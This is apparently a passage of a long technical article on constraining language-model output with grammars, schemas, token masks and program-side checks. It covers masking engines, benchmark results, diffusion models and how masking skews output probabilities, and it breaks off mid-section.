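# Symbolic control of language-model output: constrained decoding and the separation of structure from text generation

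## Where a formal structure can act on a language model

Symbolic control of language-model output is the use of explicit formal rules, such as a grammar or a logic program, to limit what a language model can produce. These rules are made of discrete symbols that a computer applies exactly, whereas the model itself works with learned numbers and probabilities. Engineers usually add such rules because a language model can follow an instruction a thousand times and then break it, and the software that receives its output often can't handle the error. A booking system that expects a date in one format, for example, can't use a conversational sentence. Engineers can either restrict the model's output as it is generated, or have an ordinary program make the important decisions and use the model to read the input and write the prose.

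### How a language model generates text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example, with a toy vocabulary of four words. A neural network scores each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

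A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, here "all". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes out about a third of the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. The chosen token is added to the text and never changed, and the network runs again on the longer text until it produces a special token that marks the end.

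The loop starts from the prompt, which usually opens with a system prompt, where whoever runs the system sets the model's task and rules, and continues with the user's message. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt doesn't change the network's weights, only the context from which it computes the probabilities. An instruction in the prompt can therefore make a forbidden answer very unlikely but cannot rule it out, because the softmax never returns exactly zero.

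### The formal structures

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of character strings. The pattern `[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}` (four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, two digits) matches 2026-03-01, but it also matches 2026-99-99, which is not a valid date.

Context-free grammars can describe brackets nested to unlimited depth, which classical regular expressions cannot. Such a grammar consists of the symbols that appear in the text, a set of names for kinds of phrase, one of those names as a starting point, and a finite list of rules for expanding each name. *Context-free languages and grammars* (Longley, 2026) gives a small grammar for arithmetic, in which an expression is a number, a variable, two expressions joined by + or ∗, or an expression in brackets. Because the rule for expressions refers to expressions, the grammar generates 5 ∗ (x + 3) and formulas nested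 far more deeply. Reference manuals for programming languages define syntax this way.

A schema specifies what form data must take. The best-known example here is JSON Schema, which describes records written in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and lists. A schema can require a field called "refund" whose value is true or false. JSON Schema's *What is a schema?* notes that because a schema cannot contain arbitrary code, it cannot express some relationships between data elements, so a complex format will probably need a second check, of the data's meaning, written in a general-purpose programming language.

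Some structures describe the world instead of the shape of a text. A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations, as when an edge labelled "capital" links Chile to Santiago. *Data Overdose?* (2025), a paper on building knowledge graphs from text, says that an ontology defines the concepts and relations of a domain and the rules that govern them. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) shows how the two fit together. The general statement "All capitals are cities" belongs in the ontology, and a program can use it to derive that Santiago is a city even if nobody entered that fact.

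A solver is a program that computes the consequences of formal statements by fixed rules. Examples include theorem provers and SMT solvers. An SMT solver determines whether a set of formulas, such as formulas about numbers, can all be true together.

### Four places for a rule

The easiest place to put any of these is the prompt. Someone pastes in the schema or writes the policy in English, and the model generates its output from that prompt. Programmers do this on a large scale with instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which tell coding agents (language models that can run other programs) how to behave in a project. *ContextCov* (2026), a system that turns such files into executable checks, cites a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories that contain them. It also explains that these files fail because the surrounding code may conflict with an instruction or a long context may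 dilute it.

A formal structure can also act on the choice of each token. After the network computes the probabilities, a program removes every token that would break the grammar or schema, and a selection rule picks from the rest. The list of remaining tokens is called the token mask.

A formal structure can also act further from the model, in the program that runs the steps. A deployed model almost always has ordinary software around it that assembles the prompt, calls the model and carries out the actions it requests. That software can do part of the work itself, such as comparing two numbers, querying a knowledge graph or calling a solver, and it can refuse an action. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives examples for an agent that handles airline tickets. The code verifies that a ticket belongs to the person asking before cancelling it,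 and blocks every tool except login until the user has logged in. These checks are simple, but Hong and colleagues found that in a widely used benchmark an airline agent could cancel a flight that had already flown, because the rule against it was in the prompt and not in the cancellation tool.

The last place a formal structure can act is after generation, when a program checks the finished output and accepts it, repairs it or sends it back. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, a 2026 paper on translating sentences into formal meaning representations, divides earlier work into constraints applied during decoding and constraints applied after it. A check at the end can use the whole output, whereas a mask must allow or block each token using only the text before it.

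A formal structure in the prompt is static context, meaning that the model receives it as text and nothing forces the output to conform. In the other three places, the structure is an active constraint that a mechanism outside the model enforces. *StateGate* (2026), a method for shortening agents' prompts, makes nearly the same distinction for single instructions. It describes an instruction in natural language as a "probabilistic obligation", which weakens as constraints accumulate and the context grows. The same instruction written as a condition that a program evaluates works equally well at any context length.

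Context can be static in the sense used here even when it is updated at every turn. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares ways of giving an agent a record of the steps in a project, where the steps depend on one another. In one arrangement, the agent gets an accurate checklist, refreshed at every turn. In another, a program works out what the record implies for the current request and inserts a direct order, such as a notice that the step is already done. Both are static context because the agent can still repeat the step. Only the last arrangement prevents this, with a gate between the agent and its actions that blocks the repetition. The gate can only block actions, so it does not help when the agent neglects a step it should take.

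Ivy, an AI coach for students, uses an algorithm to retrieve the relevant parts of a symbolic model and pass them to a language model in a prompt. *Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation* (Dass, Bowlin and colleagues, 2026) describes this structure as an active constraint rather than static context. By the definition above it is still static context, because no mechanism stops the language model from departing from what it received, though the retrieved material may well improve the answers. To tell whether such a system constrains its model, one can check what happens when the model's most probable continuation breaks a rule.

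### One refund request

Suppose a shop refunds purchases within 30 days. A customer bought a kettle on 1 March and writes on 12 April to ask for a refund. That is 42 days after the purchase, so the right answer is no.

With the rule in the system prompt, the model has to connect the rule with the message, count the days across the end of March, and base its reply on the count. A strong model will usually do all of this. But an apologetic, sympathetic message from the customer also shifts the probabilities. If the reply begins "Of course", the rest will tend to agree too, and nothing in the system prevents this.

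Now suppose the shop adds a token mask built from a schema with one field, "refund", which must be true or false. The model can no longer begin with "Of course", because no valid record starts that way. *OmniStruct* (2025), a benchmark for turning text into structured data, notes that constrained decoding guarantees the format whether or not the model follows the format instruction. Once the model has written `{"refund": `, the mask allows only tokens that lead to "true" or "false". If the model gives "true" the higher probability, greedy decoding produces `{"refund": true}`. Downstream programs accept the record because it is well-formed, and the shop pays a refund it does not owe.

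An output can be valid, meaning that it obeys the formal rules, without being correct, meaning that it is the right answer to the task. This gap appears wherever people constrain form. A database query can be valid SQL and fetch the wrong rows, and a record can match its schema and be false, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Some researchers therefore score validity and correctness separately. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tests whether each output fits its schema and, for data-extraction tasks, measures the share of field values that match the expected answers.

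The shop could have chosen a stronger rule, since a mask can enforce more than syntax. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), a method for generating plans for household robots, applies one constraint to tokens, so that every action has a real name and the right arguments, and another to whole actions, so that the steps come in a workable order and reach the goal. Such rules about meaning are harder to build and slower to run than rules about syntax, according to *AGDecode* (2026), which enforces safety rules on generated code. In the refund case, though, a mask could forbid "true" only after some program had compared the dates. That program would already have made the decision, and the mask would merely copy it into the record. More generally, *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that combine graphs with language models, treats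 building a constraint and applying it as two operations, which different components may carry out.

The shop therefore uses a program to compare the dates. The model reads the customer's message and fills in the date of purchase and the date of the request. The program subtracts the first from the second, gets 42 days, and rejects the request. It will reject any request with those two dates, no matter how moving the message is.

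The weak point is now the extraction. If the customer wrote that the kettle was bought on 1 March and delivered on 20 March, and the model enters the delivery date, the program correctly computes 23 days from the wrong date and grants the refund. A mask on the date fields would not help, since 20 March is a valid date. Zhang and colleagues' gate also depends on the model, because it acts on a record that the agent's own model compiled from the user's instructions and uses a further call to the model to match each request to a step. The best remedy is to give the model less to extract. The program can look up both dates in the shop's order records and the mail server's timestamps, so the model only has to identify the right order.

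A check after generation would catch the bad refund if it compared the dates. `{"refund": true}` passes a schema validator, and if the kettle cost $30, it also passes a rule that refunds above $50 need approval. Comparing the dates after generation depends on where they came from just as much as comparing them earlier does.

Some rules cannot be enforced this way. Hong and colleagues cite an airline policy under which the agent may not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. No simple code can determine what counts as an explicit request. A rule that blocks the compensation tool until the user types the exact word "compensation" is enforceable, but it is a different rule, and it would block a passenger who writes "I want my money back". Rules about tone have the same problem, as does the requirement that an agent state only what its sources support. If the shop decides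 to accept late returns of kettles that were "clearly faulty", a person or a model has to judge whether the fault was clear.

### Constraining the model or taking the decision away

The shop can build its system in two ways. It can let the model make the decision and constrain the generation so that the decision comes in a usable form. Or it can separate the structural decisions from the writing, so that a program determines that the deadline passed on 31 March and no refund is due, and the model puts this into a letter.

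Constraining generation makes most sense when people can specify the form of a good answer but not the answer itself. For example, a schema can list eight categories of complaint, but no formula picks the right one. Separating the decision from the text suits decisions that follow from data by rules, and it requires someone to have written those rules down. Even if the program refuses a refund, a model that writes the letter freely can still promise one, and the customer will read the letter rather than the program's record. Hong and colleagues use a fixed response template for the airline agent, so the model writes none of that message. A business that wants a warmer letter than a template allows needs another way to keep the letter consistent with the decision.

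## How grammar-constrained decoding works

In the refund example, a token mask let the model write only a valid record. Grammar-constrained decoding derives that mask from a grammar or a schema and recomputes it before every token. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), the release post for one masking program, recommends the program for enforcing formats but not for changing what a response means.

### The masking loop

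Before generation starts, a program compiles the schema into a parser, which reads text from left to right and keeps a record of where in the grammar it stands. That record is the parser's state. Every token then takes six steps:

1. The network computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary.
2. The grammar engine (the software that does the masking) works out which tokens the parser's state allows next.
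3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. The decoding rule picks a token.
6. The parser reads that token and moves to a new state.

The loop ends when the model generates the end token, which the mask allows only if the text so far is a complete record. In practice, engines combine steps 3 and 4 by setting the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before the softmax.

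Take a toy vocabulary of twelve tokens: `Of`, `{`, `{"`, `"`, `refund`, `":`, `:`, ` true`, ` false`, ` maybe`, `}` and the end token. The tokens for "true", "false" and "maybe" include the space before the word. If the schema permits only `{"refund": true}` and `{"refund": false}`, the mask depends on the text so far:

| Text so far | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|
| nothing | `{` and `{"` |
| `{` | `"` |
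| `{"` | `refund` |
| `{"refund` | `"` and `":` |
| `{"refund"` | `:` |
| `{"refund":` | ` true` and ` false` |
| `{"refund": true` or `{"refund": false` | `}` |
| a complete record | the end token |

Suppose that after reading the customer's message the model gives `Of` a probability of 0.60, `{"` 0.25 and `{` 0.05, and spreads the last 0.10 over the other nine tokens. The allowed tokens, `{"` and `{`, total 0.30. This total is called the feasible mass, and it is the probability that the unconstrained model would have followed the format at this step. Dividing by it raises `{"` to 0.83 and `{` to 0.17. If the model picks `{"`, the grammar allows only `refund` next, so that token gets probability 1 even if the network gave it 0.001. When the model reaches the field's value, ` true` rises from 0.55 to 0.61 and ` false` from 0.35 to 0.39. The ratio between allowed tokens stays the same at each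 step, but the relative probabilities of whole outputs can change.

The grammar for this record has five symbols, which are, in order, an opening brace, the field name in quotation marks, a colon, the value and a closing brace. The model's tokens don't line up with these symbols. The token `{"` contains the brace and the field name's opening quotation mark, and `":` contains its closing quotation mark and the colon. An engine that matched tokens to symbols one for one would forbid both. The model could still produce a valid record by emitting `{` and then `"`, but that split would be rare in its training text. *LLGuidance*, by Moskal, Nori and colleagues, explains that a tokenizer has one standard way to split any string, and nearly all training text follows it. A good mask therefore has to allow tokens that span more than one symbol.

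### Computing masks in advance

Finding the allowed tokens takes the most computation. Vocabularies contain between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, and early tools tested every token at every generation step. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, showed how to do most of this work once, before generation, and built the method into an open-source library called Outlines.

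Their method turns a regular expression into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the character it reads. The program runs each token's characters through the automaton from every state. If the automaton can read them all, the program adds the token to the starting state's list of allowed tokens. The resulting index is much like the table above, and during generation the engine only has to look up the current state. The average lookup time does not depend on the size of the vocabulary.

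Willard and Louf illustrate this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start the index rules out only "A". If the model picks ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain. If it picks "1" instead, every token except "A" is still possible.

A regular expression can describe a flat record such as the shop's, but not JSON in general, where lists can contain records that contain more lists. When the model closes a record with a brace, what may come next depends on what that record is inside. In a list, it can be a comma or a closing square bracket; in another record, a comma or another closing brace; and at the outermost level, the end token. A finite automaton can't track unlimited nesting because it has a fixed number of states. A pushdown automaton can, because it also has a stack. It adds an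 entry to the stack at each opening bracket and removes the latest entry at each closing one. The mask then depends on the contents of the stack as well as the state, and those contents can vary without limit, so a finite table can't store a mask for every case.

XGrammar, an engine from 2024, avoids most of this work. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the paper on its successor, describes how the older engine sorts the vocabulary in advance for each position in the grammar. Inside a JSON string, for example, an ordinary word is always allowed and a raw line break never is, whatever surrounds the string. The token `"]` closes the string and then a list, so it is allowed only if the string is in a list. XGrammar stores the results that don't depend on the surrounding structure and checks the stack only for the few tokens, like `"]`, that do.

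### Tokens that straddle symbols

Programming languages make the mismatch between tokens and symbols worse. Usually a lexer first groups characters into symbols such as names, numbers and operators, and then a parser checks their order. In Willard and Louf's Python example, the token `oo(` finishes the function name `foo` and also opens its parameter list. The lexer also can't determine from `f` alone whether the name is complete.

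*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) uses a table that lists, for every lexer state and token, the sequences of symbols the token could produce. The paper's toy language has two symbols: B, which is an "a" followed by one or more "b"s, and C, which is an "a" followed by one or more "c"s. The grammar requires them to alternate, starting with B. At the start of the output, the token "aba" completes a B and begins either another B or a C. Only C can follow B, so the engine accepts the token and at the next step allows "c" and forbids "b".

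An earlier tool, SynCode, prepared answers for every sequence of symbols up to a fixed length. Park and colleagues save work by preparing them only for sequences that some token in the vocabulary can produce, of which there are far fewer.

The engine llguidance, developed by Moskal and colleagues at Microsoft Research, does little work in advance and instead quickly checks which tokens the grammar allows. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. Suppose the grammar allows only digits and the vocabulary contains "a", "ab", "an", "and", "ant", "1", "10", "103", "108", "1e", "1e1" and "1e2". When the parser rejects "a", the engine can skip all five tokens that start with it, and rejecting "e" after "1" rules out three more. Six character checks are enough for all twelve tokens. The full grammar parser also rarely has to run, since the lexer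 alone decides more than 99% of the checks.

Engines can avoid much of the remaining delay by computing the mask on the main processor while it waits for the network to run on the graphics processor. Moskal and colleagues put this wait at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds per token, depending on the model and on how many requests the server handles together. A mask that is ready within that time adds almost no delay.

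### What masking costs

The table gives published timings. They come from different computers and different grammars, so only the large gaps mean much.

| Engine | Grammars | Preparation | Time per mask | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines, grammar module | Go, Java, Python | 2.4–4.9 s | 3.2–15.2 s | Park and colleagues |
| SynCode | Go, Java, Python | 556–3,268 s | 47–71 ms | Park and colleagues |
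| GreatGramma | Go, Java, Python | 25–261 s | 5–32 ms | Park and colleagues |
| llguidance | JSON schemas | 2 ms | 0.05 ms | Moskal and colleagues |
| llguidance | calls to tools | not given | 0.25 ms to over 1 ms | Li and colleagues |
| XGrammar-2 | JSON schemas | 5.4 ms | 0.13 ms | Li and colleagues |

GreatGramma is Park and colleagues' own tool. Its preparation time is tolerable for a language like Python, whose grammar rarely changes, because an operator only has to prepare the grammar once. It would be too slow for a service that receives a new schema with every request.

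That second situation is now common. An agent may have dozens or hundreds of tools available, each with its own schema for arguments, and the set can differ from one request to the next. Li and colleagues simulated this by drawing tools at random from a pool of 1,908. Over 100 requests, no complete grammar recurred, so storing complete grammars did not help. But an engine could reuse about 80% of the grammars' parts with 100 tools per request, and about 96% with 500. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for parts of grammars and computes other masks only when they are needed during generation. It compiled a set of realistic tool-calling grammars in about 10 milliseconds, while the original XGrammar took more than 1,000. It also lets the model write freely until it produces the tag that opens a tool call, then enforces the schema for that tool's arguments until the call is complete.

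In complete runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters, XGrammar-2 stayed within 6% of the speed of unconstrained generation. Li and colleagues were testing their own engine, and Moskal and colleagues wrote llguidance, which explains some of the gap between the two llguidance rows. The workloads also differ. Even the slower figure is about a millisecond per token, so masking is now fast enough for most uses.

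### JSONSchemaBench

Coverage is a harder problem than speed. JSON Schema has dozens of features, and an engine may support only some of them. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 real schemas from sources including public GitHub code, descriptions of software tools, configuration files for the server-management system Kubernetes, and the Washington Post's publishing system. They compared six engines: Guidance (whose core is now llguidance), Outlines, XGrammar, llama.cpp's engine, and the commercial services of OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

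A schema counted as covered if the engine accepted it and the output then passed a separate validator. The open engines all ran with the same small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which also ran without any constraint. These are the shares of schemas covered in two of the GitHub groups:

| Engine | 10–30 fields | 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 86% | 41% |
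| llama.cpp | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 59% | 3% |

Outlines did worse than no constraint, mainly because it exceeded the 40-second limit. It needed between 40 seconds and 10 minutes for some common features, such as a minimum or maximum number of list items. Even the best engine failed on more than half of the large schemas. A larger model would do better without constraints than this one did, so the engines' advantage over the bare model is probably smaller in current systems.

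Geng and colleagues also ran the open engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, mostly one per feature, with examples that an engine should permit and examples that it should block. An engine is unsound if it permits any unacceptable output and incomplete if it blocks any acceptable one. XGrammar almost never refused a schema, but it let at least one bad example through in 38 categories. Guidance let one through in only one category, but it refused to compile at least one schema in 25. For the shop, a refusal is much better than a bad output getting through, because an engineer sees the error message before any customer does.

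People are least likely to notice a constrained decoder's errors when it blocks valid outputs. The company .txt, which makes a competing engine, calls these silent errors because every output still passes the validator, even though the constraint prevents the model from giving the answer it otherwise would have. Park and colleagues encountered one when SynCode masked a valid token in Go programs.

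The model alone took about 15 to 17 milliseconds per token. Outlines and llama.cpp roughly doubled or tripled that time, while Guidance cut it to between 6 and 10 milliseconds. Guidance can be faster than the unconstrained model because the grammar sometimes allows only one continuation. After `{"` in the shop's record, for example, the engine inserts `refund` without running the network.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether masking harms the answers, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three small reasoning tasks. With Guidance, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.8% on grade-school mathematics problems, and from 50.7% to 54.0% on a task that asks for the last letters of a list of names. Accuracy rose less with the other engines, but never fell below that of the unconstrained model. All the outputs had a reasoning field before the answer field. Experiments with other formats have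 found lower accuracy.

### Commercial services

OpenAI introduced schema enforcement by masking in August 2024 under the name Structured Outputs. By May 2025 it had switched to llguidance, which according to Moskal and colleagues made enforcement faster and added support for more schema features.

Geng and colleagues' figures from early 2025 show that OpenAI and Gemini refused schemas they could not enforce. OpenAI accepted 89% of the schemas that describe software functions, and every output obeyed its schema. It accepted 30% of the GitHub schemas with 10 to 30 fields and 9% of those with 100 to 500, and nearly all the outputs complied. Gemini accepted 86% of the function schemas but only 8% of the smaller GitHub schemas. OpenAI probably accepts more schemas now.

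Supported features change with each engine version, and an engine may accept a schema without enforcing every rule in it. To test a rule, an engineer can put it in a schema, prompt the model to break it, and check whether the output does. For example, if the rule is a maximum of three items, the prompt could ask for five.

### How the guarantee fails

Masking guarantees that the text so far can still become a valid record, but not that the model will finish it. Every system sets a maximum number of tokens, and if generation reaches it after `{"refund":`, the shop receives an incomplete record. Willard and Louf's algorithm has this limit in its outer loop. JSON also allows any amount of blank space between symbols, so unless the grammar limits it, a mask will let a model write blanks until it reaches the token limit. The software that receives the output should therefore check that the model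 stopped with the end token.

The token mask does not always enforce every rule in a schema. If an engine ignores a limit on the length of a list, the output can break that limit, and only a validator run after generation can catch the error. Validation takes almost no compute, so it is worth running even when the engine has a good record.

An engine can also lead the model into a dead end. Suppose a schema requires an order code made of capital letters, a hyphen and four digits, with at most six characters. "A-1234" fits. After "AB", no valid code is possible, since the hyphen and digits would bring the length to seven. An engine that tests the pattern and the length separately will still allow "AB", because each rule can be satisfied on its own, and the model will then reach a point where every token is forbidden. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured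 Generation* (2025) gives the standard remedy for finite automata. It defines a state as live if some path leads from it to an accepting state and dead otherwise, and allows only tokens that lead to live states. For a finite automaton, a program can compute exactly which states are live. When an engine combines several kinds of rule, its developers have to make sure that it checks them together.

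Engines also have ordinary bugs. On the grammars Park and colleagues used, the original XGrammar failed to compile Java and either crashed or looped endlessly with Python and Go. Li and colleagues report that one combination of llguidance and a model server produced empty outputs with a small Qwen model and made a Llama model drift from English into other languages.

A correctly working mask can also remove an answer that the shop needed. If the schema allows only "true" and "false", the model cannot report that the message is about a different shop. The grammar has to include an option for such cases. Moskal and colleagues' sample grammar for extracting an address lets the model write either the address record or a sentence that begins with an apology and declines the request.

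### Models that do not write left to right

All of this assumes that the model writes from left to right, so that the parser always has the text so far, with no gaps. Diffusion language models instead start with a row of blanks, predict every position at once, fill in a few, and repeat until no blanks remain. A word near the end may be filled in before a word near the beginning.

Masking each position separately can produce invalid output when a model fills several positions at once. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of decimal numbers two characters long. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so the masks allow a point in each position, and the model can produce "..", which is not a number.

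One workaround is to force a diffusion model to write from left to right and use an ordinary mask. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with four diffusion models in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*. On C++ problems, LLaDA-8B produced syntactically valid programs 74.2% of the time without constraints, but only 66.3% when forced to write from left to right. In one case they examined, a different model repeated the same statement until it reached the length limit.

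Another approach checks whether the blanks can be filled to give a valid program. An earlier method did this but assumed each gap could hold any number of tokens, although the number of blanks is fixed, so it can reach dead ends. Suppose a C++ program contains "for (", then one blank, then ")". The method accepts the closing bracket, but the loop can't be completed because it needs two semicolons between the brackets, which normally take two tokens.

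LAVE, a 2026 method from Zhang, Li and colleagues, uses the model's own predictions to fill the blanks. Whenever the model proposes a token, LAVE samples up to ten ways of filling the blanks before it and checks each resulting text with an ordinary parser. It accepts the token if at least one of these texts could still be completed as a valid program. After five rejections in a row, it replaces the beginning of the text with the last version that passed. In a trial on C++ programs that could be completed, the check recognized 97% to 98% of them with ten samples.

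LAVE raised the share of valid C++ programs from LLaDA-8B to 90.9% and the share of valid JSON records from 85.4% to 99.5%. The share of valid Java programs stayed between 91% and 93% across the four models, mostly because Java programs are long and ran into the 256-token limit. Correctness rose much less. The share of LLaDA-8B's C++ programs that passed their tests rose from 16.3% to 19.5%. The gap between validity and correctness was widest for SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters. LAVE made almost every SMILES output valid, but none of the models ever produced the right molecule.

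Dang and Ermon object that drawing samples and checking them can't guarantee success within a fixed number of draws. Their method is exact, but it handles only finite automata, not the more expressive context-free grammars. At each round, a backward pass computes, for every position and every automaton state, the total probability of all valid ways to finish the sequence. The program then draws a complete sequence and weights each choice by that total, so it never makes a choice that rules out a valid ending. It keeps some positions, blanks out the others and starts the next round. A straightforward version more than doubled the running time. Dang and Ermon reduced the extra time to 4% by repeatedly splitting the sequence in half and working on the halves in parallel.

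Every output obeyed its automaton, but the effect on accuracy varied widely by task. When the diffusion model Dream-7B had to write Python-style function calls, the constraint raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 22.4% to 69.7%. Only 36.0% of its unconstrained outputs had the right form, so formatting errors accounted for much of its low accuracy. On translating questions into SQL, accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 53.0%, although more than a quarter of the unconstrained queries had broken the rules. Correcting their form evidently did not make them fetch the right rows.

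On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 100%. The automaton for that task accepts only correct equations that end in the target, so the program that built it had already solved the puzzle, and the model only chose among the solutions.

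## How masking tokens changes the model's probabilities

Masking can change the relative probabilities of whole outputs because a token that obeys the rule now can leave only unlikely continuations. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule. The mask then blocks "age", so the model has to continue from "mortg" with text it would otherwise almost never produce.

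### Masking and exact conditioning

Let p(z) be the probability that the unconstrained model gives to a whole output z, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At every step, masking divides the chosen token's probability by the feasible mass at that point. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, multiply these divisions together. For a valid output of T tokens, with feasible masses α₁ to α_T along its path, this gives:

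masked probability of z = p(z) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

Exact conditioning would do something simpler. It would take the model's distribution over complete outputs, throw away the invalid ones and scale up the rest:

conditional probability of z = p(z) / Z

Here Z is the total probability of all valid outputs. Since Z is the same for every valid output, exact conditioning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two. Masking changes that ratio because the product of feasible masses differs from path to path. It gives the biggest boost to outputs with small feasible masses along the way, where the model was most likely to leave the format.

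Reddy and colleagues measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of one distribution's probabilities to another's, taken over draws from the first. Masking multiplies every allowed token's probability by 1/α, where α is the feasible mass, so the divergence at one step is log(1/α). In the refund record, the first step had a feasible mass of 0.30, which gives a divergence of 1.20 (in natural logarithms). The forced token `refund` had a feasible mass of 0.001, which gives 6.91, and the choice between "true" and "false" had 0.90, which gives 0.11. For whole outputs, the divergence is the expected sum of these per-step divergences, which Reddy and colleagues call the projection tax.

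In one small example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with a JSON record containing one answer field. The feasible mass, meaning the probability the model gave to tokens the format allowed, stayed below 0.53 throughout and was close to zero for the first tokens, where the model would normally have begun a sentence. The masked model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct x = 14.

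A high tax does not always mean that masking has changed the odds between answers. Every valid record in this example opens with the same brace, quotation marks and field name, so the feasible masses up to the answer are identical for 27 and 14 and cancel out. Exact conditioning would therefore have produced 27 about as often as masking did. The problem is more likely that the model has to answer immediately, and after an opening it would rarely write, which a better masking method can't fix. Reddy and colleagues' remedy changes the context by having the model write a free-text draft and read it before writing the record.

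Masking can change the ratio between the probabilities of two valid outputs only at the steps after they diverge. In the refund record, "true" and "false" diverge at the last field and only a closing brace follows, so the odds stay close to 0.55 to 0.35. A large change is more likely when an early choice leads to very different continuations.

### Seventeen valid strings

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) work through such a case in *The Parser Already Knows*. A model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar allows any string that starts with 1, but a string that starts with 0 must contain only 0s. The seventeen valid strings are therefore 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1.

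Both digits are allowed at the first step, so the feasible mass is 1. If the model writes 0, the mask allows only 0 at each of the four remaining steps, where the feasible mass is 1/2. The product of the feasible masses is then 1/16, and dividing the string's original probability of 1/32 by 1/16 gives 1/2. If the model writes 1, the mask never removes anything, so the product is 1 and the string keeps its original probability.

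| String | Model alone | With mask | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| 11111, and each of the other 15 that start with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| each of the 15 invalid strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The projection tax in this example averages 1.39. For the half of outputs that are 00000, it is log 2 at each of four steps, or 2.77 in total, and for the other half it is zero. Exact conditioning has a tax of log(32/17), or 0.63, the minimum for any method restricted to valid strings. Reddy and colleagues show that masking makes the smallest possible change at each step, but here those changes add up to more than twice the smallest possible change overall.

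*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang et al., 2024) reports prompting Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends in 1. Without a mask, about 90% of its strings did. With a mask enforcing the paper's grammar, only 30% did. The model gave 0 and 1 about equal probability as the first digit, but the grammar allowed only 00000 among strings starting with 0, so the mask forced the model to finish that string whenever it started with 0.

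### Why masking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) proved an apparently opposite result. If the prompt, the expected output format and the reasoning already written are held fixed, and the correct answer satisfies the constraint, masking never lowers the probability of that answer. Each feasible mass is at most 1, so their product is at most 1, and dividing by it cannot make a probability smaller. The probability rises if, at any step toward the correct answer, the mask removes a token that the model might have produced.

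Greedy decoding has the same property for a simpler reason. If the most probable token at every step leads to a correct and valid answer, the mask removes none of those tokens, and they remain the most probable.

The binary strings illustrate both the theorem and the distortion. Suppose 11111 is the correct answer. Its probability is 1/32 with or without the mask. But the fifteen invalid strings had a total probability of 15/32, and masking gave all of it to 00000. That wrong answer was as likely as the correct one before masking and is now sixteen times as likely. Exact conditioning would have shared the 15/32 equally among all seventeen valid strings, nearly doubling the chance of 11111.

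How much this matters depends on how the output is used. If a program takes one answer and marks it right or wrong, masking does no worse than leaving the model unconstrained. If the program draws fifty answers and keeps the most common one, it will almost always choose 00000, although the model never favoured it. Park, Wang and colleagues mention that masking also causes problems when a model is asked for a varied set of test cases for a program. With this grammar, half the test cases would be the same string.

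The theorem also depends on the scoring rule. Nguyen and colleagues treat a correct answer as wrong if it cannot be extracted in the expected format, so a valid JSON record inside a Markdown code fence (the marks that set off a block of code) scores zero. They acknowledge that this may seem harsh. If a grader would accept the fenced record, a mask that allows only a bare record removes answers that would have been marked correct, and the proof no longer holds unless the schema allows the fence too. The strict scoring also explains why Mixtral's fall from 90% to 30% is not a counterexample. Many of its unconstrained strings were not five digits long, so they were already wrong under the theorem's scoring.

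The proof has three more conditions:

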